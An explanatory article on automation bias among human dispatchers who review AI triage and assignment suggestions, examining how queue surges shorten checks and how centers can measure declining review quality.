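# Automation Bias and Human Review of AI Recommendations When Dispatch Queues Surge

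## What does a dispatcher do with AI recommendations, and what counts as a surge?

Dispatchers match requests for help to the people and vehicles that can answer them. They work for ambulance services, police forces, electric utilities, appliance repair firms and driverless taxi companies. Software increasingly makes recommendations, such as how urgent a case is or which crew should go, and the dispatcher accepts, changes or rejects them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a recommendation instead of finding and weighing the facts oneself. Psychologists have studied it since at least the 1990s, at first largely with aircraft cockpits in mind. In dispatch, other cases are also waiting, and the queue can grow within minutes to many times its usual length.

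### One case, from call to ambulance

A woman calls the emergency number because her father has fallen in the kitchen and seems confused. While the dispatcher takes the address and asks questions, software transcribes the call and suggests an entry: a fall, no serious injury, low priority, next free ambulance. The dispatcher can see both the suggestion and the transcript. About a minute into the call, the daughter mentioned that her father cannot lift his left arm, a warning sign of stroke. A dispatcher who notices that line raises the priority and sends the nearest crew, but one who misses it presses "accept" and the father waits for the next free ambulance.

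The case has gone through intake, an AI suggestion, a human check and a decision. The reviewer is whoever performs the check, usually the dispatcher, though in larger centers one employee may take the call and another assign the ambulance. Desks that otherwise have little in common follow the same steps.

| Setting | Intake | A typical AI suggestion | What the reviewer can check it against | Decision |
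|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | Emergency call | Type of case and priority | The caller's answers, the transcript | Which ambulance goes, and how soon |
| Police | Call, alarm or sensor alert | Whether to open an incident, and of what type | The caller's account, earlier calls from the address | Which unit goes, if any |
| Power restoration | Customer reports, meter signals | The likely failed equipment, the order of repairs | The network map, word from crews on site | Which crew goes to which line |
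| Field service | A customer's fault report | A technician, a part and a time | Service history, model number | The visit |
| Remote help for driverless vehicles | A request from the vehicle itself | A way past the obstacle | Camera pictures | Approve, change, or send someone out |

The desks differ most in how long a dispatcher can take to check a recommendation. A customer with a broken dishwasher can wait until tomorrow while the dispatcher rechecks the part number, but a driverless car may be stopped in a traffic lane until the dispatcher responds.

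### How much of this AI does now

The newest figure on AI use in US emergency dispatch dates from December 2026. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on the answers of 740 emergency communications professionals and found that 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes centers that are still comparing products, so the share using AI daily must be lower. The respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating. They broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

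Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, an article by the chief executive of a company that sells such software, also reports a figure of 42%, but as the share of surveyed centers that were interested in AI and did not yet use it. Among centers that already had AI, one in four used it for live transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated triage (sorting calls by urgency) or virtual assistants. Yet 49% of respondents named automated triage as something that would most lighten their load, second only to translation at 55%. Police1, reporting on a 2025 survey of 1,379 public safety professionals, put automated screening of calls at just 4% of centers. Triage is the task in which the software makes a judgment that a dispatcher then has to review, and on these figures interest in it was much higher than its use.

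Dispatch centers' uses of AI vary. Fairfax County, Virginia, is adding live transcription and translation, according to the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software monitors calls for keywords and alerts supervisors to critical incidents so they can follow the call live, according to CISA (2025), the federal cybersecurity agency. Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts planned to phase in AI on non-emergency calls, with support for several languages, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). Motorola Solutions says the AI in its *Dispatcher Assist Suite* suggests next steps, such as creating an incident or running a license plate, but its product page doesn't show how many dispatchers act on the suggestions.

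How much a person can check depends on how the AI is used. A dispatcher can compare a transcript with what they have just heard, but a dispatcher who does not speak the caller's language has almost nothing to compare a translation with. When software settles a call by itself, no one reviews it. In NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the 911 director of Monterey County, California, says the county's AI system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them, about 30%, without a call-taker. NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), which draws on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews, reports an average reduction in non-emergency calls of 36% for Monterey County and of up to 40% for Jeffcom 911 in Colorado. These percentages measure how much work call-takers were spared, not how many callers the software sorted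 wrongly.

Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical 911 calls since 2023. EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026) reported that the department did not tell the public for more than two years. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), a 2019 memo had warned that such software could introduce bias by accent, disability and race, and the department did not address the warning before it began using AI. Experts have since called for a suspension until the city completes a public evaluation. The memo gives no error rate. If the warning was right, wrong suggestions would disproportionately affect certain callers, and a dispatcher's general sense that the tool is usually right would be least reliable for them.

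### How the check fails

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues formally defined automation bias as the use of automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as a dispatcher reading "low priority" and asking the caller nothing further.

Two kinds of mistake can follow. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, defines a commission error as following a wrong automated directive without verifying it, or despite contrary information from elsewhere. The dispatcher who accepts "low priority" for the man with the limp arm makes this error. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automation did not detect it. Suppose the center's software flags probable strokes but does not flag this call. A dispatcher who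 would ordinarily have asked about speech and arms skips those questions because there is no flag.

Skitka's wording of the commission error covers both a dispatcher who never opened the transcript and one who read the line about the arm but trusted the software anyway. Some later writers define the error more narrowly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, for instance, reserves it for clinicians who follow incorrect AI advice despite having information that contradicts it. The wider definition suits dispatch better, because a shortage of time will plausibly lead more dispatchers to skip the transcript. But if the daughter had never mentioned the arm and no reasonable question would have brought it out, accepting the suggestion would have been bad luck rather than a failure of review.

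One of Skitka's experiments distinguished these errors from ordinary inattention by comparing students with and without an automated aid. Eighty students worked through eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. On six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, which students followed 3.92 times on average; 23.1% followed it all six times. The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Students in a flight simulation are very different from dispatchers in a 911 center, but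 the result is a concern for anyone running one, because it shows that a tool can improve average performance while making people worse at handling the cases where it fails.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, typically while busy with something else. A dispatcher who stops opening transcripts while coordinating three crews by radio is complacent if the software misjudges one call in twenty. The same habit might be sensible with software that errs once in a hundred thousand routine bookings, so complacency can't be judged from the rate of checking alone. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and that experts show it as well as novices. It also concluded that complacency and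 automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both, which is the main theoretical reason to worry about a busy dispatch desk.

Reviewers can also make the opposite error, disuse, which means ignoring or rejecting automated advice that is right. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) traced disuse commonly to false alarms, which often arise because whoever sets the alarm's threshold forgets how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of every 1,000 callers are reporting a cardiac arrest, and an alert catches 9 of them but also goes off on 5% of the other calls. That is about 50 false alerts for 9 true ones. A dispatcher who has just dismissed six false alerts in a row has correctly learned that the tool is often wrong, but dismissing the seventh is still disuse if the patient's heart has stopped.

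All these terms concern whether the reviewer decides correctly, and none covers when the decision comes. Suppose the dispatcher spots the line about the arm, but only after the suggestion has sat unread for eleven minutes behind other cases. The decision is right, but the father may still be worse off. Or suppose the software suggested "stroke, highest priority" from the start, and the suggestion waited eleven minutes for approval. The AI and the dispatcher were both right, and the check itself caused the harm. Wrong approvals and late approvals need separate counts because the obvious way to reduce one tends to increase the other. Spending more time on each case catches more errors but makes everyone else wait longer.

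### Three shapes of surge

A surge is a period in which cases arrive faster than the staff on duty can handle them at their usual pace. For example, three dispatchers who each spend four minutes on a case can together handle 45 cases an hour. If 60 an hour arrive and they keep to that pace, the queue grows by 15 every hour. If they cut each case to three minutes, no queue forms, but it is still a surge because they are spending a quarter less time than usual on each case.

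Severe weather brings sudden clusters of cases, many of them duplicates. NTIA's 2024 material notes that most centers face a spike of non-emergency calls in a storm, such as weather inquiries and damage reports, and that all calls traditionally pass through the same queue. Police1 reports that in 79% of centers the same staff take emergency and non-emergency calls. A caller with a tree across the drive can therefore be ahead of one whose father has had a stroke. Duplicates are tempting to approve without careful review. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) reports that the city has AI screen calls from near a known crash when every operator is busy. The danger is that a call that resembles thirty others may be about a second crash. The example desk receives 35 cases an hour on a normal day, and a storm that brings 90 an hour for two hours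 leaves 90 cases waiting. Once the weather clears, the desk has room for only ten extra cases an hour, so it needs nine hours to catch up.

When infrastructure fails, many identical requests come at once. During a blackout, every driverless car that approaches a junction with dead traffic lights may send the same request for help, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025. If a hundred such requests reached the example desk within ten minutes, nearly all would still be waiting when the ten minutes were up, and the last would be answered more than two hours later. Because the requests are alike, the AI's suggestions are too, so one sound judgment might settle the whole batch, but a reviewer who mistakes a bad suggestion for a good one can send it out a hundred times.

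A mass product recall is slower. The manufacturer announces it, so the repair service knows that demand is coming and roughly how many units were sold. The cases are nearly identical: the same appliance, the same part, and an AI suggestion that differs only in the technician and the date. If the desk now gets 50 cases an hour through an eight-hour day, it falls behind by 40 a day and has 200 waiting after a five-day week, although no single hour looked like an emergency. Requests then keep arriving for months from owners who missed the first notice, moved house or bought the appliance secondhand. Some of them will have a variant that needs a different part, and the reviewer will already have approved the usual part hundreds of times.

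## How does a longer queue reduce the checking of each case?

When a surge forces dispatchers to spend less time on each case, checking the AI's recommendation is usually the easiest step to shorten. Dispatchers still need an address before they can send an ambulance, but they can press "accept" without opening the transcript.

### Six dispatchers, 360 minutes

Suppose each case takes one of six dispatchers three minutes of attention. The dispatcher spends two minutes on the call, the radio and the record, and one checking the AI's suggestion. Together, the six have 360 minutes of attention an hour. Ninety cases an hour take 270 of those minutes, so utilization (the work arriving per hour divided by the work the staff can do per hour) is 75%.

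At 150 cases an hour, the same routine would need 450 minutes, which is 125% of the time the desk has. Without changes, the queue grows by 30 cases every hour. To hold it steady, the dispatchers must handle each case in 2.4 minutes. If the first two minutes can't shrink, that leaves 24 seconds for checking, and at 180 cases an hour there would be no time left to check.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper about institutions overwhelmed by AI-written submissions, gives the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the review time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers either skip some items or skim all of them. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but for six dispatchers with fixed habits it follows from arithmetic.

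How many errors get through depends on how quickly checking finds them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of AI-assisted work published in May 2026, assume that the chance of an error surviving a check of length r is

p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p0 is the chance that the AI's output is wrong before review, p∞ is the part of that chance that no amount of checking can remove, and κ (kappa) measures how fast the reviewer finds errors. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, enough checking would find every error, and κ is 2 per minute. Then each 21 seconds of checking halves the errors that remain.

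| Cases per hour | Utilization with a full check | Checking time per case | Errors caught per hour | Errors missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 75% | 60 seconds | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| 120 | 100% | 60 seconds | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 150 | 125% | 24 seconds | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 180 | 150% | none | 0 | 9 |

The number of cases doubles from the top row to the bottom, while the number of missed errors rises about fifteenfold. The number of errors dispatchers catch barely changes between 90 and 150 cases an hour, but the number they miss rises more than fivefold. A supervisor who counts only corrections would see nothing wrong. Naito makes the same point more generally, that institutions respond to the errors reviewers find while the others go unnoticed.

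These figures depend on the shape of the curve. Under the formula, the first seconds of a check catch the most errors, which may be wrong for dispatch. If a dispatcher needs 20 seconds to open the transcript and find the right place, a 24-second check catches few errors, and misses rise from 1.2 an hour at 90 cases to 6.6 at 150. Some errors may also be impossible to catch by checking, such as a bad translation from a language the dispatcher doesn't speak. If those make up a fifth of the AI's errors, the desk misses 1.4 an hour even on a quiet night.

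Dispatchers might instead check some cases fully and accept the AI's recommendations on the rest unchecked. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economic model of AI and labor demand, treats checking this way. In its example, software can check a fifth of AI outputs and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% get checked. When volume doubles, the share falls to 40%. If the six dispatchers worked this way at 150 cases an hour, they would have time to check 60 of them fully and would miss 4.9 errors an hour, compared with 3.4 if they skimmed every case. With the 20-second start-up time, skimming becomes the worse choice, with 6.6 errors missed an hour compared with 5.3 for full checks on some cases.

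### Waiting starts before the desk is full

Cases don't arrive at even intervals, so a queue forms well below 100% utilization. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average service time

The first factor is congestion, where ρ (rho) is utilization. The second is variability, where c² is the variance of the service time divided by the square of its mean. The calculation treats the whole team as a single server, so a three-minute case occupies the six-person desk for half a minute. If c² is 1, the average wait is 1.5 minutes at 75% utilization, 4.5 minutes at 90%, and about 50 minutes at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% takes only eleven more cases an hour. If the six people worked separately, the waits would be somewhat different but would rise just as steeply.

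The formula assumes that cases arrive independently. For clustered arrivals, an approximation by the mathematician John Kingman replaces the 1 in the variability factor with a measure of how bunched the arrivals are. If that measure is 4, as it might be when a storm front crosses a county, the waits above become two and a half times as long. At 100% utilization or more, neither formula gives a finite wait, because the queue keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts. The 24-second check is therefore slightly more time than reviewers can spend on each case, since it balances the average load and leaves no slack for ten minutes of above-average load.

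### Errors that come back as work

Some missed errors return to the desk. The crew reaches the man who fell in his kitchen, radios in that he has had a stroke, and the dispatcher has to reopen the case and perhaps find another unit. Bartolucci and Vivo write the human time that an AI-assisted task takes as

T = r + MR

where M is 1 if an error escapes and causes further work, and 0 if not, and R is the time that the further work takes. Its average is r + p(r)μ, with μ (mu) the average repair time.

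In the six-dispatcher example, suppose each missed error takes up 20 minutes of dispatcher time before the surge is over. At 150 cases an hour with 24-second checks, the 3.4 missed errors create 67 minutes of extra work an hour, more than one dispatcher can supply, and the queue grows after all. It would grow with any other length of check too, because longer checks take too much time and shorter ones let through too many errors that create work later. The desk can handle the most cases with checks of about 21 seconds, which let it keep up with roughly 126 cases an hour.

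With these numbers, checking saves staff time overall once fixing an error takes more than ten minutes on average. A wrong dishwasher part may take the repair desk that long to put right, but not until next week, so skipping the check still shortens today's queue. If the harm from a misjudged stroke falls on the patient, the dispatch desk's records may show no rework. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the AI looks cheaper than it is when its errors affect customers or another team instead.

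Rework also lengthens the queue by making the time each case takes less predictable. In one of their examples, a task takes a person an hour by hand and 51 minutes on average with AI, but most AI-assisted tasks take half an hour and a few take several hours. Their waiting-time formula includes the variance in task times, so the AI-assisted queue can be slower even though the average task is faster. When manual work would fill half the team's time, the formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without. When it would fill 90%, the average wait is 3.1 hours with AI and 5 hours without. The two waits are equal at about 76%, so AI that slows the queue on an ordinary day can still shorten it in a surge.

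### The price of a reviewer's minute

In the example so far, checking gets whatever time is left over. Bartolucci and Vivo let the reviewer choose, and work out how long a sensible one would check. The reviewer glances at the AI's output and forms an estimate, π (pi), of the chance that it is wrong. If a wrong output gets through, the loss is K. A minute of checking has a cost, θ (theta), because everyone further back in the queue waits longer. The reviewer picks the checking time r that makes the total as small as possible:

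θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The first term grows with every minute of checking and the second shrinks, quickly at first and then more slowly. Checking is worth starting only if the second term initially falls faster than the first one rises, which happens when π is above the threshold

π* = θ/(κK)

Below the threshold the best checking time is zero. Above it, the best time is

r* = (1/κ) ln(κKπ/θ)

Suppose κ is again 2 per minute and an escaped error carries a loss of 100 points. On a quiet night, when a minute of reviewer time is worth 4 points, the threshold is 2%. A suggestion with a 5% chance of being wrong gets a 27-second check, and one with a 15% chance gets a full minute. If a longer queue raises the value of a minute to 20 points, the threshold rises to 10%. The first suggestion then gets no check and the second gets 12 seconds. The reviewer checks a suggestion only until its remaining risk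 falls to the threshold, so the riskier suggestion ends up with a 10% chance of being wrong, up from 2%.

The cost θ is the cost of waiting, multiplied by the arrival rate and by how much the average wait grows when each case takes slightly longer. Other things equal, halving the team's spare capacity quadruples θ, which raises the threshold. But shorter checks also change the queue, since they free some time now and send back more errors later. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore look for a value of θ that is consistent with the queue it produces. There can be more than one, and they report the lowest, which a lightly loaded team would reach. The higher values describe a team stuck with a long queue and little checking. The model doesn't cover how a team might move from one state to the other, though a surge could plausibly cause it.

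In their worked calibration, two streams of work arrive at the same rate, 0.75 tasks per unit of time, but the second contains more outputs that look risky. The threshold for careful checking rises from 0.106 in the first stream to 0.329 in the second, so a reviewer who thinks an output has a 30% chance of being wrong would check it carefully in the first and not at all in the second. Utilization rises only from 50% to 62%, so neither team is close to overload.

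This calibration makes the mix of tasks riskier but keeps their number the same, so it doesn't simulate a surge. Bartolucci and Vivo expect more arrivals to raise the threshold too, but they describe that as plausible, not automatic, because the workload adjusts along with the checking. A storm would probably bring both more calls and more unusual ones.

### When AI rescues an overloaded desk

The same model contains a test of whether AI can stop a queue from growing. Call the average human time for a task done by hand τH, and the average with AI, including review and rework, τA. AI can help only if

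τA = r + p(r)μ < τH

If manual work alone would overload the team, it must send more than a fraction (λτH − C) / (λ(τH − τA)) of tasks through the AI, where λ (lambda) is the arrival rate and C is the team's capacity. If λτA is at least C, the team is overloaded even when it sends every task through the AI.

Suppose each of six dispatchers takes four minutes to handle a case without AI and three minutes with it, plus 20 minutes to repair each of the few errors that survive a full check. The average with AI is then about 3.1 minutes. At 100 cases an hour, manual work would take 400 minutes, but the six dispatchers have only 360, so they must send at least 46% of cases through the AI to keep up. At 110 cases an hour, the share rises to 84%. From about 115, they can't keep up even if every case goes through the AI, unless they check less. This calculation requires the human time spent on review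 and repair, not a supplier's figure for how fast the software produces a suggestion.

### How far to trust the model

Bartolucci and Vivo present reduced checking as a rational response to a queue that arises in their model without any cognitive bias. A center could therefore replace every complacent dispatcher with a perfectly attentive one and still see checks shorten. But whether shorter checks are rational depends on K. The model uses the same K for every error, while a dispatch queue can include both strokes and complaints about barking dogs. If K is ten times as large and θ stays the same, the threshold is a tenth as high, so the model gives no reason to skip checking a possible stroke. Someone also has to choose K, and a dispatcher whose supervisor watches waiting times but never hears about errors will act as though K were small.

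The model's assumption about judging risk seems weaker than its assumption of rationality. It assumes that a reviewer's glance takes no time and that π is a sound estimate. But "fall, no serious injury" looks safe because the software missed the line about the arm, and a dispatcher has to open the transcript to find that out. Glances also take time. At ten seconds each, 150 of them would use 25 of the 60 minutes the desk has left for checking each hour.

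The paper has no field data. Its parameters are illustrative, and its example tasks, such as reviewing code or legal files, take much longer than a 911 call. The waiting-time formula describes a long-run average under steady arrivals, and a two-hour storm ends before that average settles. The formula also assumes that the team's capacity is fixed, but people can work faster. Researchers have measured how much faster, and what drawbacks this has.

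### What people do when the queue grows

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied patient transport at a large US teaching hospital, where a dispatcher assigned each request to a transporter. They measured load as the share of transporters who were busy. Across 17,000 trips, a 20% increase in load was associated with trips about 3% faster, but trips became slower when load had been unusually high over the previous four hours. The hospital kept no record of patients taken to the wrong place, so the study can't show whether haste caused mistakes.

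A 3% gain is small. If the six dispatchers responded as the transporters did, going from 75% busy to completely busy would take about nine seconds off a three-minute case. They could then handle 126 cases an hour instead of 120. To reach 150, they would have to leave out some of the work. The comparison is rough because dispatchers can skip checks, while transporters have to cover the full distance.

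In the other group, 2,740 heart-surgery patients, a 10% increase in the unit's load was associated with stays about 20% shorter. Kc and Terwiesch found no significant effect of current load on deaths in the hospital, and early discharge was linked to extra deaths in fewer than one in a thousand cases. But when occupancy had run ten percentage points above normal for the week before a patient's admission, the risk of dying in the hospital was about 2.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 6.8%. For a dispatch center, this would make the tenth hour of a storm more worrying than the first, although surgery and dispatch are too different for the numbers to carry over.

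Later studies found that a heavier workload can also slow work down. Berry Jaeker and Tucker (2017), in *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, found that patients' stays first lengthen as a hospital fills, then shorten as staff discharge people early, and lengthen again beyond 93% occupancy, when employees can no longer make up for the workload by working harder. Having more cases open at once can slow people down from the start. KC, quoted by Emory Business, reports that each additional patient slows an emergency nurse by 17% and an attending physician by 1.4%.

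Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2018) reviewed this literature in *Load Effect on Service Times* and answered the question of how load affects service time with "It depends." They break service time into the amount of work in a case divided by the speed of working, plus any delay during which nobody is working on the case. A dispatcher can shorten the logged time by typing faster, which increases speed, or by no longer opening transcripts, which removes some of the work. Of these two changes, only skipping the transcripts endangers the caller with the limp arm.

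Patent offices provide better evidence than hospitals of how time affects checking. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed US examiners through promotions that cut the hours they had for each application. In artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at a senior one. Using data on 1.4 million applications, they estimated that roughly halving the time raised the share of applications granted by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take the most work. The extra patents seem to have been poorer, since owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

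At the patent office, an examiner who doesn't write down a reason to reject an application has to grant it, so running out of time favors approval, much as an "accept" button does. Some promotions reduce both the examiner's time and supervision, so reduced supervision could explain part of the rise in approvals, but other promotions cut only the time. The bigger difference from dispatch is that the office sets the time for each application in advance, so examiners weren't reacting to a sudden surge in their queue.

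In 2002, the US government sped up deportation cases, and a surge of immigration appeals raised the caseloads of two appeals courts by more than 40%. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) examined how those courts handled unrelated civil appeals, in which judges review lower-court decisions. Both courts began to reverse the lower courts less often, while reversal rates in the other appeals courts stayed fairly flat. One of the two had been short of judges in the late 1990s, when five of its thirteen seats fell vacant. Its reversals dropped, then rebounded once new judges arrived.

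The judges' situation is close to that of a dispatcher with an AI suggestion, because both are given a decision that is less work to accept than to overturn. The study is convincing because the surge increased the judges' workload without changing the unrelated civil appeals. The override rate fell, but Huang had no independent record of which rulings were wrong, so the judges may have missed errors or may have stopped overturning decisions that were good enough. The study also doesn't identify whether the change came about through judges, clerks or court procedures.

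None of these reviewers had AI advice. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) had people serve customers in a laboratory queue with an algorithm that recommended what to tell each customer. The experiment had roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency*. Participants were more willing to use the advice when the queue was heavier or the algorithm was better. They became faster than people without an algorithm only when the queue was heavy and the algorithm was the better one, and in the later rounds they increasingly took its advice by default. The better algorithm improved their recommendations, while the worse one made them slightly poorer than those of participants without an algorithm.

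## How can one tell whether human review has got worse?

The override rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers reject or change, is a poor guide to whether dispatchers have started accepting the AI's advice by default, because it counts rejections of wrong advice together with rejections of right advice. A supervisor who suspects this problem will probably look at the override rate first, since software can log it without anyone having to find out who was right.

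### The same override rate twice

Suppose a center compares 1,000 recommendations from quiet shifts with 1,000 from a surge, when unusual cases make the AI wrong more often.

| | Calm | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 120 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 | 48 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 60 | 52 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 72 |

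The override rate has not changed, but the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, has halved, and reviewers miss seven times as many errors as before.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI builds and tests, recommends comparing the override rate with the AI's measured error rate, since an operator who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing. That comparison would expose reviewers who approve everything, but here it wrongly makes review look better in the surge than on quiet shifts. In the surge, reviewers override 10% of recommendations and the AI is wrong in 12%, so the rates seem well matched. On the quiet shifts, reviewers seem to override twice as often as they should.

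*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were fairly priced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, close to the 25% that was wrong, but about two-thirds of their overrides rejected correct advice. Overall accuracy was misleading too. With the most detailed display, participants got more cases right than with the plainest (66.9% compared with 61.8%) but overrode less of the AI's wrong advice (35.4% compared with 43.8%). They followed the AI more often, which raises overall accuracy when the AI is usually right.

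### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar research, separates how well people recognize errors from how readily they reject. It needs two proportions: H, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject (the catch rate), and F, the share of right recommendations that they reject. From these come the sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c:

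d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1.

On the quiet shifts, H is 0.80 and F is 60/950, or 0.063. That gives a d′ of about 2.4 (0.84 + 1.53) and a c of about 0.34. In the surge, H is 0.40 and F is 52/880, or 0.059, so d′ falls to about 1.3 and c rises to about 0.91.

A d′ of zero means that reviewers reject correct and incorrect recommendations equally often, and a higher d′ means that they distinguish the two better. A positive c means that they lean toward accepting. If the reviewers in the example had only become more reluctant to reject, their d′ would have stayed at 2.4, and they would have rejected about 4 correct recommendations while catching 40% of the errors. They rejected 52, so they had become worse at recognizing errors.

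Reviewers rejected about 6% of right recommendations both times, so their threshold for finding a case suspicious enough to reject was about the same as before. The rise in c occurred because c measures how far that threshold is from the midpoint between a typical right case and a typical wrong one, and the midpoint moved when the two became harder to tell apart.

Good reviewers would have become more willing to reject recommendations during the surge. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula for the best threshold for rejecting a recommendation. For dispatch, this is the ratio of right to wrong recommendations, multiplied by the stakes of a right one and divided by the stakes of a wrong one. The ratio falls from 19 on the quiet shifts to about 7 in the surge, so with the same stakes the threshold should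 drop by more than half. On the same scale, the reviewers' actual threshold, e^(d′c), rises from about 2.3 to 3.3. The time lost to each needless rejection does matter more in a surge, but it would have to matter a great deal more to justify the higher threshold.

The used-car experiment shows the opposite pattern. Its percentages give a d′ that rises from about 0.3 with the plainest display to 0.4 with the most detailed, while c rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The extra detail mostly made people more willing to accept. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies of AI advice often report accuracy and agreement, which can hide such a shift.

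Both formulas assume that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong recommendations. They also fail at rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. A common fix is to add half a case to each count, but a d′ based on a handful of errors remains unreliable.

### Other traces of checking

A dispatcher who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without the AI. The most direct test of automation bias therefore has the reviewer record a judgment, see the AI's advice and then decide. Researchers take the cases where the reviewer was right at first and the AI was wrong, and count how often the reviewer switches. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used a sequence like this. They point out that counting how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer cannot show whether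 those people were right to do so.

Dispatchers at a busy desk don't have time to record a first judgment. Recording one may also change the review being measured. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists the practice among the conditions for good review, so dispatchers who do it for a study may check more carefully than they otherwise would.

A comparison group working without AI can stand in for the judgments dispatchers would make before seeing the advice. In the model from *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people get a case right despite wrong advice only if they would have been right alone and then reject the advice. Suppose that when the AI's advice is wrong, dispatchers who don't see it are right in 90% of cases and those who do are right in 60%. The advice would have overturned a third of the correct judgments, since 1 − 60/90 is one third. The estimate depends on the two groups being equally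 skilled and handling equally hard cases.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a dispatcher at an electric utility expects a repair to take two hours, sees the AI's forecast of six and settles on five, the weight on the AI's advice is 3/4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The measure doesn't suit a choice between two ambulances, and it is undefined when the AI and the dispatcher start from the same number. It also doesn't show whether moving toward six hours was wise. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the general point that describing how far people rely on AI is simpler than measuring whether they should. In a surge study, a rising weight on bad forecasts would suggest that review had got worse.

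Review time is easier to record. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not reveal. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though part of the difference may be time spent fixing the defect. Their stated confidence was not a useful warning, because they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses.

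In dispatch, measured review time includes time the dispatcher spends answering the radio, and an experienced dispatcher may need less time than a new one. Review time therefore works best as a minimum for identifying approvals that were too fast to include a proper check. If nobody can read the relevant part of a transcript in under eight seconds, a dispatcher who approves a recommendation after three seconds has not read that part before approving it.

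Software can also log what a reviewer opens before deciding. The log shows when a dispatcher decided without opening the transcript, but not whether a dispatcher who opened it read it. Reviewers who do check can still miss an error. Some of the programmers ran checks too general to reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

Eye tracking comes closer to recording attention, but the results can be confusing. Across all the programmers, their eyes rested on fewer points per minute in tasks where they caught the defect. But the 16 who caught one defect and missed another rested their eyes on more points per minute when they caught it. Dissanayake and colleagues concluded that gaze was not a reliable marker by itself.

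### Comparing quiet hours with busy ones

To relate review quality to load, a center can sort cases into bands by how many others were waiting when the reviewer opened each one, or by utilization over the previous half hour. The choice matters because, just after a storm, utilization may be back at 75% while 60 cases are still waiting. A center should fix the bands before looking at the results and record how long the surge has lasted, because the hospital studies linked sustained load to worse outcomes than a brief peak.

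A surge changes the cases as well as the reviewers. Suppose dispatchers always catch 90% of obvious AI errors and 40% of subtle ones. If 80% of the errors are obvious on a quiet night, dispatchers catch 80% of all errors. If a storm brings more unusual cases and only 20% of the errors are obvious, the catch rate drops to 50%, even though dispatchers are checking just as carefully. Comparing calls of the same type, such as falls, removes some of this distortion, but a fall during an ice storm may still be harder to judge.

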